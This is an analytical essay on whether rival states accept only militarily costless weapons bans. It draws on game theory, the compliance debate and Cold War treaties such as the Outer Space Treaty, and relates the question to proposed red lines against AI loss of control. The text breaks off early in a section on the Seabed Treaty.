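# Do rival states agree only to prohibitions that cost them nothing militarily? Arms control and AI loss of control

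## What does it mean for a prohibition to cost a state nothing?

Arms control refers to agreements in which states regulate some part of their military power. These agreements may cover the location, number, readiness or type of forces and weapons, as Larsen (2002) explains in *An Introduction to Arms Control*. States can make them by treaty, parallel declarations or unspoken understanding. Some agreements keep a technology from spreading, while others ban a weapon outright, cap its numbers, or restrict its use in war. Unlike disarmament, which aims for fewer weapons, arms control uses limits as a means to security, and can even allow more of a weapon if that makes a crisis less likely to end in war.

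Arms control agreements are rare, which is odd given what weapons cost. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016, and Coe and Vaynman (2019) point out in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that rivals could in principle negotiate the same division of power without paying for the arms. Sceptics explain the agreements that do exist by arguing that rivals ban only the weapons or practices that neither of them wants. If this strong form of the claim is right, the bans change very little.

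The best-known earlier version of this claim is a paradox that the strategist Colin Gray set out in 1992. Bauer, writing on conventional arms after the Cold War, summarises it as saying that arms control is impossible when needed and not necessary when possible. On this view, states that fear each other will not give up what they might need in a fight, and by the time they are willing, the hostility that made limits worth having has faded. Keith Payne argues similarly in the foreword to Dodge's *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (2026) that hostile states will not limit capabilities they think critical to their political goals, and that authoritarian ones typically violate restrictions that become inconvenient. Dodge also complains that the United States keeps even to the "spirit" of its treaties while its adversaries ignore them. If so, the simplest version of the claim is incomplete, because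 the same treaty can have a military cost for one signatory and none for another, and the cost has to be assessed separately for each state.

The weaker form of the claim is that the less military advantage states give up under a ban, the more likely they are to sign and keep it. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, come close to this position after reviewing cases from ancient prohibitions on poison to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. They rank military value above every other influence on whether states want a ban, and they concede that most successful bans cover weapons that are not particularly effective. But they call it "oversimplified" to conclude that states can never ban a useful weapon. A single case of two rivals signing and keeping a ban on a weapon they both badly wanted would refute the strong form. The weaker form allows for such exceptions,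 so only a comparison across many cases, including bans that states refused, could refute it.

### Why the question arises for AI

Governments now face proposals for prohibitions on artificial intelligence that seem to cost them nothing in this sense, many of them called red lines. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign that began in September 2025 and has the support of more than 300 prominent figures, defines these as prohibitions on AI uses or behaviours too dangerous to permit "under any circumstances". *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, explains that a ban on a use, such as mass surveillance, binds the people who deploy a system, while a ban on a behaviour, such as a system copying itself without human approval, restricts how engineers design it.

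Many researchers worry most about loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intent and they cannot reliably correct or stop it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reserves the term for severe cases, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and lists three conditions for them: the system can undermine control, it tends to use that capability, and people have deployed it where it has the opportunity. Experts disagree widely about how likely such cases are. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines loss of control more broadly to include people passively ceding control to machines, and allows that the loss may be accidental or intentional.

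Hardly any government would choose to lose control of its own AI, so a promise not to do so seems to give up nothing. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described a related promise in similar terms. In November 2026 he announced that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and said this had "nothing to do with competition" (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Whether any such promise costs a state nothing depends on which costs one counts.

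### Four costs

Sceptics usually take the cost of a prohibition to be the capability a state forgoes. The size of that cost is the weapon's military value, which is how much the state's own planners think the weapon adds to its prospects in war or its bargaining power. The definition includes bargaining power because a weapon can benefit a state without anyone firing it. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state that has newly armed would do better in a conflict, so its rival must offer it a more generous settlement to keep the peace.

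Verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement, also puts a state at a disadvantage, mostly by revealing information. Inspectors who visit a base to confirm that it holds no banned weapons may learn how to attack the base, or notice that other forces there are weaker than they look. Some bans avoid this problem because each side can check the other from outside with satellites and spies. The inspectors' budget matters much less. Coe and Vaynman call it typically negligible compared with the costs of arming and conflict.

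A prohibition also limits a state's freedom to change its plans. A government that has no use for a weapon today may still hesitate to renounce it, especially if the technology is new. Scharre and Lamberth note that states are reluctant to give up a capability whose military value they do not yet know. Withdrawal clauses preserve some of this freedom, but a state that openly leaves a treaty also warns its rival.

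Finally, the other side may cheat. *Why Arms Control?* (Wolfsthal 2020), a defence of nuclear treaties by a former White House official, calls this an "ever-present risk" and argues that good agreements assume it and include enough verification to leave time for a response. The harm from undetected cheating depends on what the honest party did after signing. A state that would never have built the weapon, and that changes nothing else, is no worse off than it would have been without the treaty. It loses only if the treaty led it to relax, by dropping a defence or moving intelligence officers to other work.

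An invented case shows how widely these costs can differ. Two rival states, Arden and Belmar, share a shallow sea. Both navies have studied a torpedo that scatters radioactive dust, and both have rejected it because the currents would carry the dust back to their own ports. Neither has spent money on it. A ban would take no capability away from either state.

Now suppose Arden and Belmar try to write a ban on dust torpedoes. A dust torpedo looks like any other from the outside, so Belmar asks to put inspectors in Arden's torpedo rooms. The inspectors would quickly discover that half of Arden's submarines are waiting for repairs, which Arden has kept hidden. The draft forbids "any torpedo containing radioactive material", which could also cover an unarmed underwater drone that Arden's engineers have begun to sketch, since it would fit a torpedo tube and run on a small nuclear battery. Arden's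 finance ministry also wants to close the harbour decontamination unit once the ban is in force. If it did, and Belmar then built the torpedo in secret, Arden would be worse off than without the ban.

Negotiators can trade one of these costs for another. Dropping the inspections protects Arden's secret but makes cheating easier, and a narrower text saves the drone but may open a loophole. These costs could still give Arden good reason to refuse a ban on a weapon it does not want, so the absence of a treaty is poor evidence that states valued the weapon. Likewise, an agreement that costs nothing in one respect may have large costs overall. To keep the sceptics' claim testable, the term "costless prohibition" should refer to capability alone. It should mean a ban on something the signatories would not have built or done anyway, so that keeping it gives up no military advantage they want. The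 other three costs then need to be assessed separately.

### When does either side gain by cheating?

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, gives a sharper way to describe what a ban asks of a state. In the tables below, each cell gives Arden's payoff and then Belmar's, and 4 is the best outcome for a player. A weapon that each side would like to have, whatever the other does, produces a prisoners' dilemma:

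| | Belmar keeps the ban | Belmar builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Arden keeps the ban** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Arden builds** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Belmar keeps the ban, Arden gets 4 by building the weapon and 3 by keeping the ban. If Belmar builds, Arden gets 2 by building and 1 by keeping the ban. Arden does better by building in both cases, and the same is true for Belmar, so both build and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both kept the ban. A state that keeps a ban on such a weapon therefore gives something up even when its rival complies.

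A coordination problem looks similar but behaves differently:

| | Belmar keeps the ban | Belmar builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Arden keeps the ban** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **Arden builds** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here Arden wants the weapon only as an answer to Belmar's. If Belmar refrains, cheating lowers Arden's payoff from 4 to 3. The agreement can still fail if either side fears that the other will build. With these numbers, Arden should keep the ban if it thinks the chance that Belmar will keep it is better than one half, and should build if it thinks the chance is worse. Both sides can end up building a weapon that neither would have wanted if it had trusted the other, so an agreement that reassures them can be very valuable even though they give up nothing by keeping it. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* implicitly puts its proposals in or near this category when it argues that even rival governments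 share an interest in avoiding disasters that would cross their borders.

The dust torpedo fits neither table. Arden would not build it even if it knew that Belmar was building one, so the two states have no problem to solve. Two questions to a state's planners distinguish these situations: would they build the weapon if their rival never did, and would they build it if their rival did? Yes to both indicates a prisoners' dilemma, yes only to the second indicates a coordination problem, and no to both means that the ban is costless in the strict sense.

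Scholars have long argued over how common each situation is. According to Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), some influential writers in the 1980s held that cooperation is harder in situations like the prisoners' dilemma than in tasks such as choosing a telecommunications standard, and implied that the harder situations are more fundamental in world politics. Snidal, in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma* (1985), objected to the habit of treating every cooperation problem as a prisoners' dilemma.

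Rivals can sometimes sustain a costly ban if they deal with each other repeatedly, because a cheat risks losing the benefits of the agreement later. Coe and Vaynman write down the temptation such a ban has to overcome. Suppose that trying to arm costs a state k in each period and succeeds with probability λ. Let W be the state's expected value from a conflict once it has the weapon, V what it gets if the deal collapses, and δ the weight it gives to the next period relative to this one. The temptation to cheat is then

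δλ(W − V) − k.

A deal without inspections is possible only if the reward the state stands to lose, multiplied by the chance that its rival finds out, is at least this number. If the number is zero or negative, the condition holds however poor the monitoring is. The analysis leaves out states that would not arm even without a deal ("We discard this uninteresting case"), because they need no deal. The strong form of the sceptics' claim is that every ban rivals have signed falls under this discarded case. The model assumes that each state knows how much the other wants the weapon, but real rivals often have to guess.

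### Keeping the claim open to refutation

The sceptics' claim can easily become circular by accident. Someone may explain a ban by saying that neither rival wanted the weapon, when the only evidence for this is the ban itself. Every treaty would then support the claim, and none could count against it.

A prohibition costs a state the military advantage it gives up, even if the state gains more from its rivals' restraint. Scharre and Lamberth offer chemical weapons as a case of restraint over something useful, because the mere threat of gas forces troops into masks that restrict their breathing and spoil their aim. They argue that most states have refrained because the added suffering and the fear of retaliation outweigh that advantage. A sceptic who concludes that gas was therefore worth nothing on balance, and that the ban cost nothing, is making a less obvious version of the earlier mistake.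 If we subtract the benefit of a rival's restraint from the cost, then every treaty a sensible government signs costs nothing, because governments do not knowingly sign treaties that leave them worse off.

The sceptic's answer has some force against a ban on *use*. Fear of retaliation deters states with or without a treaty, so a state that would never have dared to use gas gives up little by promising not to. A state that promises not to *possess* gas gives up more, because it loses the stockpile that deterred others from using gas against it. In both cases, the right comparison is between what the state does under the agreement and what it would have done without one. Political scientists call this difference the depth of cooperation.

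Nobody can observe that alternative history, so the evidence has to come from what governments wrote and spent before they signed. Military staff papers are the most direct source, since they record what planners thought a weapon would do for them. Larsen reports that the United States decided that keeping chemical and biological weapons would not enhance its security even if other states still had them. If planners reached this conclusion in a staff paper written before the negotiations, the answer to both of their questions would be no, whatever outside analysts think about gas masks. But staff papers have their own bias, because a service that operates a weapon has reasons to praise it.

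Budgets are relatively hard to fake, so they help show whether a state still wanted a weapon when it agreed to ban it. If production was growing at the date of signature, the state was not about to abandon the weapon. If the weapon had no funding, the state may not have wanted it, or the weapon may have been too new or too secret to appear in the accounts. Cancelled programmes need careful dating. A ban cost a government little if it had already dropped the project because of failed trials, but if it dropped the project because a ban was coming, the cancellation is a cost of the ban. War plans show whether commanders had assigned the weapon a role, and procurement plans show what they meant to buy next.

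All of this evidence should date from the time of signature or earlier, because the question is what planners thought they were giving up at the time, even if they turned out to be wrong. Scharre and Lamberth observe that technology can make a capability more valuable over time, as it did with air power, so a ban that required no military sacrifice when states signed it may require a substantial one later.

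## Why can a good record of compliance mislead?

Governments seem to keep most of the treaties they sign, but this does not show that treaties restrain them. The record would look just as good if, as sceptics claim, states agreed only to what they already meant to do. In the 1990s, lawyers and political scientists argued over how to interpret this record. They took many of their examples from trade and the environment, but the argument applies to arms control as well.

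### The managerial view

Critics called the optimists the managerial school because they treated broken treaties as problems to manage, not offences to punish. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue that states generally tend to comply. Officials save effort by following an existing rule instead of weighing each decision afresh. Treaties also tend to reflect the interests of the states that sign them, since each government bargains with other states and among its own ministries before it accepts a text. And governments, like people, feel some obligation to obey the law.

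On this view, states usually break treaties because the text is ambiguous, because they lack the money or skill to do what they promised, or because the change takes time, rather than because they have decided to cheat. Four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 agreement to protect the ozone layer, only about half of its members had fully reported their consumption of the harmful chemicals, as the treaty required. Most of the others were developing countries that needed technical help, which sanctions would not have provided. Chayes and Chayes prefer better ways to settle disputes, more aid and openness, and what they call "jawboning", in which other states keep asking a suspected violator to explain itself until it runs out of excuses.

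Their main example from arms control is a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against missiles, required early-warning radars to be on the edge of a country's territory, but this one was about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. American officials raised the matter for years before the Soviet government admitted the breach and agreed to eliminate the radar. The treaty stayed in force throughout. But the United States also linked the dispute to progress on future agreements, which looks much like a threat of punishment.

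Chayes and Chayes treat general compliance as a working assumption, useful for people who want to improve treaties, rather than as a finding. They quote the lawyer Louis Henkin's remark that almost all nations observe almost all of their obligations almost all of the time, and point out that people repeat it without offering any evidence. Compliance also seems hard to count. Iraq, for example, had invaded Iran and Kuwait but had respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia.

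They also note that states can comply perfectly with an agreement that achieves nothing. The parties to the international whaling convention kept fully to its quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high. Elsewhere they acknowledge that important states may refuse strict rules if they doubt that others will keep them, and that negotiators may then settle for a looser agreement. If this happens often, the good record is much less encouraging, because it reflects how loose the agreements are.

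### Easy pieces and easy treaties

In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) developed this explanation into the standard objection to the managerial school. They accept that states rarely violate treaties and rarely enforce them, but deny that this shows enforcement is unnecessary.

They explain why with a story about a school board member who supports cutting the music budget. A teacher warns her that the cuts will ruin the school orchestras. To check, the board member attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75 per cent less, and fifteen in a rival district that made no cuts. She hears few mistakes in either district and concludes that rehearsals do not matter. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier music, playing Haydn where they would once have tried Mahler or Stravinsky.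 Unless she accounts for the difficulty of the pieces, she can learn little about the effect of the cuts by counting mistakes.

States seldom spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect someone to break, so the treaties that exist are not a fair sample of those that states could have written. Because of this selection effect, a high rate of compliance could mean either that states keep whatever they sign or that they agree only to terms they would follow anyway.

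It is hard to tell from a good record of compliance whether a state keeps inconvenient commitments or rarely makes them. Chayes and Chayes, on the managerial side, cite a survey of two hundred years of American foreign relations by the political scientist Robert Keohane. He found only forty interesting cases in which a commitment was inconvenient enough to raise a serious question about keeping it. Chayes and Chayes take this as a sign that wilful violation is rare, but we would also expect few such cases if the United States had mostly avoided making inconvenient commitments.

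To compare treaties, we need a measure that corresponds to the difficulty of the music. Downs and colleagues propose the depth of cooperation. Ideally, depth would measure how much of the benefit of perfect cooperation a treaty captures, but nobody knows what a perfect treaty would achieve. They therefore use the more practical definition given earlier, which is how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. A prohibition that requires states to give up nothing has a depth of zero. Because depth depends on what the text demands, a deep treaty that everyone ignores is still deep.

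### How deep can a tariff treaty go?

Downs and colleagues use a model of trade to show why deeper treaties need more enforcement. Two states protect their industries with tariffs. Each would like to keep its own tariff high while the other lowers its tariff, so they face a prisoners' dilemma. Without a treaty, both set tariffs of 100 per cent. A treaty would require both to cut their tariffs by the same proportion.

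If one state cheats, the other punishes it by raising its own tariff again for a fixed number of periods, *n*, and both go without the benefits of the treaty until the punishment ends. The discount factor δ, the weight a state gives to the next period relative to this one, is 0.95, which corresponds to an interest rate of about 5 per cent. Cheating does not pay if

temptation ≤ benefit × (δ + δ² + … + δⁿ)

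Here the temptation is what a state gains in one period by cheating instead of complying, and the benefit is what it gains in one period from having the treaty rather than no treaty. The sum in brackets converts the benefits lost in later periods into their value today. A state that cheats loses 0.95 times the benefit from one period of punishment, and about 1.85 times the benefit from two. Longer punishments deter more, but the loss can't exceed 19 times the benefit (0.95 divided by 0.05), which is what the state loses if the treaty collapses for good.

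Two periods of punishment are enough to stop both states from cheating on a 5 per cent cut, which lowers tariffs from 100 to 95 per cent. Deeper cuts require longer punishments. At a cut of 37.19 per cent, which leaves tariffs at about 63 per cent, only permanently ending the treaty will deter cheating. No punishment of this kind can sustain a deeper cut, even if that cut would make both states better off.

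This ceiling exists because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Before the treaty, each state has already set its tariff at the level that suits it best, given what the other is doing. A state loses almost nothing by making a small cut from that level, just as a step away from the top of a rounded hill loses almost no height, while the other state's cut brings it a real gain. Each further cut it makes brings a larger loss than the last.

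The same result follows from the approximate formula for each state's welfare in the article's appendix. If both sides cut their tariffs by a small amount *x*, then

benefit ≈ αx + βx²  and  temptation ≈ γx²

where α, β and γ are constants, and α and γ are positive. When *x* is small, the βx² term hardly matters. Doubling the cut then roughly doubles the benefit, but it quadruples the temptation.

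The figures of 5 and 37.19 per cent depend on the numbers chosen for the example, so they cannot be used to estimate how many missiles two rivals could agree to scrap. The model also suits limits on quantities better than bans, because states can lower a ceiling on missiles a little at a time, whereas a ban on a useful weapon may require a large sacrifice at once. More generally, states can keep shallow agreements with little enforcement, so the success of such agreements is poor evidence about deeper ones.

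Downs and colleagues look for this pattern where rules became stricter over time. The earlier world trade regime, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, authorised sanctions only once. When states agreed to much deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization, which authorises retaliation unless its members unanimously object. Downs and colleagues doubt that governments would have accepted the deeper cuts without this protection against cheating.

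Both sides in the debate cite oil tankers as evidence. From 1954, international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but captains could easily exceed the limit unseen. In 1978 governments began to require separate ballast tanks, which stop oil from mixing with the water that ships pump out. Compliance with the new rule was close to 100 per cent. Chayes and Chayes describe it as a better-designed rule that port authorities could easily check. Downs and colleagues point out that authorities could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which would cost its operator about $20,000 a day. The change made cheating easier to see and more expensive, so we cannot tell from this case which mattered more.

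### What would states have done anyway?

Downs and colleagues suggest measuring an agreement's depth against either what states were doing when they signed or what they would have been doing later if the trend before signing had continued. They call both baselines "quite crude".

The two can give very different answers. Suppose that Arden, the invented state from the previous section, has 100 missiles and has been adding ten a year. It signs a treaty that caps its force at 120 for the next five years. Arden doesn't have to cut the force it had at signature and can add twenty more missiles. But if the trend had continued, it would have reached 150, so by that measure it gives up thirty. If a staff paper from before the talks shows that Arden had already planned to stop at 115, it gives up no missiles by signing.

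The Montreal Protocol poses the same problem. Downs and colleagues class it as shallow, partly because most of the cuts in emissions came before states ratified it. They cite research concluding that the protocol recorded reductions polluters were already willing to make. This may be correct, but ratification is a late starting point. Companies that expect a rule have reason to prepare for it, so the treaty could have caused some of the early cuts.

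Large political changes make a baseline even less reliable. Downs and colleagues concede that the arms treaties from the end of the Cold War look deep, but they hesitate to count them as deep because the earlier trend in weapons production came from a Soviet system that no longer existed. This caution is reasonable, but it makes their thesis harder to refute, since hostile states that make a deep agreement may well be changing in other ways at the same time.

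They also concede that some deep agreements "clearly do" occur without much enforcement. They admit that their argument "fizzles" if prisoners' dilemmas are much less common among important treaties than game theorists assume, and that this is hard to settle because a government's true preferences are so hard to observe. They offer their historical cases as exceptions to the managerial school's sweeping claims, not as typical examples. They say that new technology, changing prices, new ideas and domestic political change have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined.

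So their argument proves that even a perfect compliance rate cannot show that treaties bind the states that sign them. It does not prove that every treaty is shallow, and a shallow treaty may still be worth having. Downs and colleagues see nothing wrong with shallow agreements in themselves, and Chayes and Chayes defend starting with modest obligations and tightening them later. The members of the Montreal Protocol, for example, first agreed to halve their consumption of the main ozone-destroying chemicals, and within three years agreed to phase them out.

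### Gray's paradox

Downs and colleagues think states could cooperate more deeply if they were willing to punish cheating. Colin Gray, the strategist whose paradox was described earlier, thought the obstacle was the rivalry itself, which better enforcement would not remove. Gray's *House of Cards* (1992) argues that the more motivated states are to fight each other, the less interest they have in limiting their weapons. Payne, a long-time colleague, writes in his tribute to Gray, *On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control* (2020), that Gray studied the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s and the Soviet-American talks and concluded that arms control is "either impossible or unimportant", depending on whether the states are enemies or friends.

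The argument assumes that political hostility leads states both to acquire weapons and to refuse limits on them. Gray made a similar point in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Arms Control Does Not Control Arms* (1993), which compares modern controls on the spread of missiles and nuclear technology with a Roman emperor's ban in 455 on selling arms to barbarians. Such measures inconvenience a determined buyer, but the main problem is why the buyer wants weapons. If this is right, negotiators who work on the weapons are addressing an effect of the hostility rather than the hostility itself.

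Gray had put this less firmly in a 1982 essay, reissued in *On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control* (2026), where he asked whether control of the arms race would first require "a major change in the nature of the Soviet polity". Events since then give the idea some support. Payne notes that American hopes for arms control were largely frustrated until relations improved dramatically with the Soviet collapse, and were frustrated again when relations with Russia soured. He also quotes Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, who thought politics drove the success of arms control much more than the reverse.

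The institute's current staff apply the paradox to today's rivals. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, observes that the United States could easily reach agreements with Britain or France but has no use for them. The states it would want to limit are Russia and China, which he argues are building up their forces to overturn the international order that Washington wants to stabilise. He would keep talking to them but would not negotiate. Dodge concludes that the United States would probably be safer without the usual kind of arms control treaty.

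These writers also accuse Moscow of repeated cheating, which fits poorly with the strong form of the sceptics' claim. A state has no reason to cheat on a ban on something it doesn't want. If the Soviet Union broke its agreements to gain an advantage, either it had signed away something it wanted or it came to want the thing later. In a related argument, Downs and colleagues say that violations are a better guide than treaties to what states really want, because selection distorts them less.

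The sceptics' claims about the ABM Treaty are also in tension. Trachtenberg argues that Moscow used the treaty to hold back American technology in a field where the Soviet Union was behind. If he is right, two hostile states signed an agreement that made at least one of them give up something important, even if it was a bad bargain for the United States. Sceptics can argue that a treaty changed nothing or that it put the United States at a disadvantage, but they cannot consistently argue both.

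### Agreements in bad times

Egel and Vaynman (2021) reply in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, a War on the Rocks article, that states have signed agreements in bad times as well as good. They cite the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated during a tense period. They also cite agreements from calmer times, including the first strategic arms agreement of 1972 and the Moscow Treaty of 2002. In their view, each rival needs to believe that the other sees some benefit in a deal, but they do not need to trust each other.

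This is plausible because even bitter rivals can share an interest in avoiding waste. In *No Losers*, Perkovich quotes a secret letter that President Lyndon Johnson sent to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in January 1967. Johnson warned that if both sides built missile defences and then more missiles to get through them, they would incur "colossal costs" without making their people much safer. The letter began the process that led to the 1972 agreements.

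The examples are weaker evidence against Gray's paradox than they seem. Two of the three come from periods of relative calm, as the paradox would predict. The third, the INF treaty, is hard to classify. President Reagan proposed its core in 1981, when relations were very poor, but the Soviet government accepted it six years later under Mikhail Gorbachev, who was already changing Soviet policy. Whether the treaty counts as an agreement between enemies or a product of the thaw may therefore depend on whether we date it by its proposal or its signature. To avoid circular reasoning, we would have to measure hostility without looking at whether the two sides reached a deal.

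A list of signed treaties has the same weakness as a compliance rate, because it leaves out the agreements that rivals never reached. Even one clear case of a deep treaty between hostile states would not show whether hostility makes such treaties less likely. Egel and Vaynman do not really dispute that it could, since they accept that political conditions matter.

They have a better answer to the other half of the paradox, that arms control is unimportant when relations are good. States can use friendly periods to agree on limits that will be useful if relations get worse. Egel and Vaynman point to the confidence-building measures that European states adopted at the end of the Cold War, which were still reducing military risks in 2021 despite the hostility between Washington and Moscow. Perkovich goes further and argues that restraint can itself improve relations, which makes further restraint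 easier. But he also says that much of this protection has since disappeared. The United States and Russia have abandoned several of their agreements, and Russia suspended its participation in New START's transparency arrangements a year after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. New START was the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear forces.

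## Which weapons bans gave up little when they were signed?

Several Cold War agreements appear to fit the sceptics' claim that rival states accept only bans that make them give up nothing of military value. Article IV of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons from orbit, and the 1971 Seabed Treaty bans them from the ocean floor. The 1977 Environmental Modification Convention forbids states to use large changes in the weather and other natural processes as weapons. A 1980 protocol bans weapons that wound with fragments X-rays cannot detect. None of these agreements required either superpower to scrap anything, but whether the superpowers gave up anything of military value depends on what each government was planning when it signed.

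### Bombs in orbit

Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty forbids states to put nuclear weapons or "any other kinds of weapons of mass destruction" in orbit around the Earth, on the Moon, or anywhere else in space. It does not cover ballistic missiles, because they pass through space without entering orbit. It also allows spy satellites and conventional weapons in orbit. Arthur Goldberg, who negotiated the treaty for the United States, told the Senate that a weapon of mass destruction meant one as deadly as a nuclear weapon, according to *Weapon of Mass Destruction* (1967), an extract from the hearings that Japan's space agency, JAXA, hosts on its website.

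Most of this wording comes from a United Nations resolution that both superpowers supported in October 1963, so the best evidence of what they gave up dates from before then. American experts had doubted the value of orbital bombs for years. *The Province of All Mankind* (Buono, 2025), a history of American space policy, quotes a 1955 report in which the National Security Council concluded that a satellite would "always be a poor choice" for attacking targets on Earth. In 1958 the Air Force generals Curtis LeMay and Donald Putt pressed for research on orbital bombardment, but the deputy defence secretary, Donald Quarles, forbade the Air Force even to consider it in its plans.

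A bomb in low orbit circles the Earth in about ninety minutes while the planet turns beneath it, so it can strike a given target only at certain times of day. To threaten the target continuously, a state would need many bombs, all of them visible to its rival's radars. *Soviet Orbital Rockets and the US MOL* (1966), a briefing paper for American negotiators that the National Reconnaissance Office later released, rated orbital weapons below ordinary intercontinental missiles on cost, reaction time, vulnerability and several other counts.

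In September 1962 another deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that the United States had no programme to put such weapons in orbit. His speech is weaker evidence than the earlier reports because, according to Buono, it began a public campaign by the Kennedy administration, which was already considering a ban and wanted to present its military satellites as peaceful. Gilpatric also warned that the United States would follow if the Soviet Union put weapons in space. If that warning is taken at face value, orbital bombs were a coordination problem.

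The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, were less willing to rule the weapon out. They argued that orbital weapons might soon compete with missiles launched from land and sea, and that a ban would let the Soviet Union develop them in secret without fear of being overtaken. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, October 8, among Committee of Principals* records a meeting nine days before the UN vote. The Joint Chiefs' representative said that they had wanted to reserve the right to orbit small nuclear weapons, and the president's science adviser understood that they wanted to allow for anti-missile satellites. Paul Nitze, speaking for the Defense Department, admitted that nobody had a clear idea why they needed the exception. Secretary of State Dean Rusk replied that if they could not say the ban covered all nuclear weapons, they "had better not go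 into the arrangement at all", and the Joint Chiefs' representative agreed.

The treaty later removed any doubt by naming nuclear weapons explicitly. This mattered in June 1967, when the *New York Times* reported an alleged Pentagon plan for nuclear-armed anti-missile satellites. According to The Space Review's *Bombs in orbit?*, the State Department concluded internally that such a system would violate the treaty. The ban therefore took an option away from the United States, though not one its planners could yet justify. The State Department's *Planning Implications for National Security of Outer Space in the 1970s*, a report written from the perspective of 1963, similarly foresaw no orbital weapon that would transform the military balance, but called for research to continue in case one appeared.

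The closest thing to an American programme was the X-20, a planned spaceplane. One version would have carried nuclear bombs, according to *The FOBS of War* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2005). The Defense Department cancelled the X-20 in December 1963, two months after the UN resolution. The ban probably wasn't the reason, since Gilpatric had ruled out orbital weapons more than a year earlier and the bomber was only one of several uses the Air Force had proposed for the plane.

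Even with so little at stake, the two governments took well over a year to agree. Kennedy's advisers first recommended opposing a separate ban because it did not provide for inspections. In October 1962 Soviet officials replied to an American approach by demanding the removal of American bases in Europe and Asia. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), the talks moved quickly once Raymond Garthoff, an American official, made clear that Washington would not insist on inspection. Before the agreement, an observer could easily have concluded that one side badly wanted the bombs.

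### The Soviet orbital missile

The Soviet Union did want a weapon that used orbit, though not quite in the way the treaty forbids. American officials called it the fractional orbital bombardment system, or FOBS. An ordinary intercontinental missile climbs about 800 miles and approaches the United States over the Arctic, where early-warning radars can detect it. FOBS would instead enter an orbit about 100 miles up, then fire a rocket to slow its warhead and bring it down before it completed an orbit. It could fly over the South Pole and arrive behind the radars.

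Moscow spent too much on weapons of this kind to have considered them useless. Soviet engineers began designing them in 1961 and 1962, so Moscow already had a programme when it accepted the UN resolution. Test launches began in December 1965 and continued through 1967, the year of the treaty. The Soviet armed forces built 18 silos, activated their first unit in August 1969, and took the last missile off duty in 1983.

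Moscow justified the missile by reading the ban narrowly. In December 1965 the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, pointed out to American diplomats that the UN resolution did not forbid the development or production of orbital weapons. When Defense Secretary Robert McNamara revealed the tests in November 1967, the American government made a similar argument. In a telegram now in the LBJ Library's file of declassified papers, *Further Thoughts on FOBS* (2025), the State Department told its embassies that even a test with a live warhead would not break the treaty, because the warhead would not complete an orbit.

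Edward Welsh, who ran the White House's space council, disagreed. He noted that Article IV does not mention a full orbit, and argued that an object is in orbit as soon as it has the height and speed to go round the Earth. His reading of the text is hard to fault. The official answer was that the negotiators had meant to stop states from keeping bombs overhead in peacetime, whereas FOBS would stay in its silo until a war. The Space Review attributes the lenient reading mainly to diplomacy, because the administration needed Soviet help to finish the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

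McNamara also played down the missile's value. In the LBJ Library's transcript of his announcement, *News Conference of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara* (1967), he said the United States had examined the idea some years earlier and decided it did not need one. FOBS was less accurate than an ordinary missile and carried a much smaller payload. He thought its one plausible use was to destroy American bombers before they could take off, and he said new radars were already restoring the lost warning time.

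The treaty had been in force for less than a month, so he had an obvious reason to sound calm. As recently as that August, the United States had no means of detecting a FOBS attack, according to the archive's summary of a State Department intelligence note, Hughes's *Tests of Soviet Fractional Orbital Bombardment System (FOBS)* (1967). White House staff disagreed in private. Robert Ginsburgh, a military adviser, suggested that the Soviet Union could explode a FOBS warhead over the United States every two minutes or so to keep American missiles pinned in their silos until other weapons took over. He called the Soviet decision "not militarily irrational". His colleague Spurgeon Keeny answered that this tactic would use up much of the Soviet missile force without destroying anything, while American bombers and submarines struck back.

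The treaty banned something slightly different from what either man was discussing, however. A reporter asked McNamara whether the Soviet Union could leave the weapon in orbit for several circuits before bringing it down. McNamara said it could but would gain nothing, because the weapon would be exposed to attack and give more warning, besides breaking the agreement. The United States had about 40 bomber bases, so the Soviet Union would have to orbit many warheads to destroy them. The treaty banned this inferior, multi-orbit version and, as both governments read it, allowed the one Moscow was building.

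### Missiles on the ocean floor

The Seabed Treaty forbids states to place nuclear weapons on or under the ocean floor more than twelve miles from the coast. The ban also covers launchers and any other facilities "specifically designed" to store, test or use the weapons, according to the text reproduced by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). The ban does not apply to a coastal state within twelve miles of its own shore.

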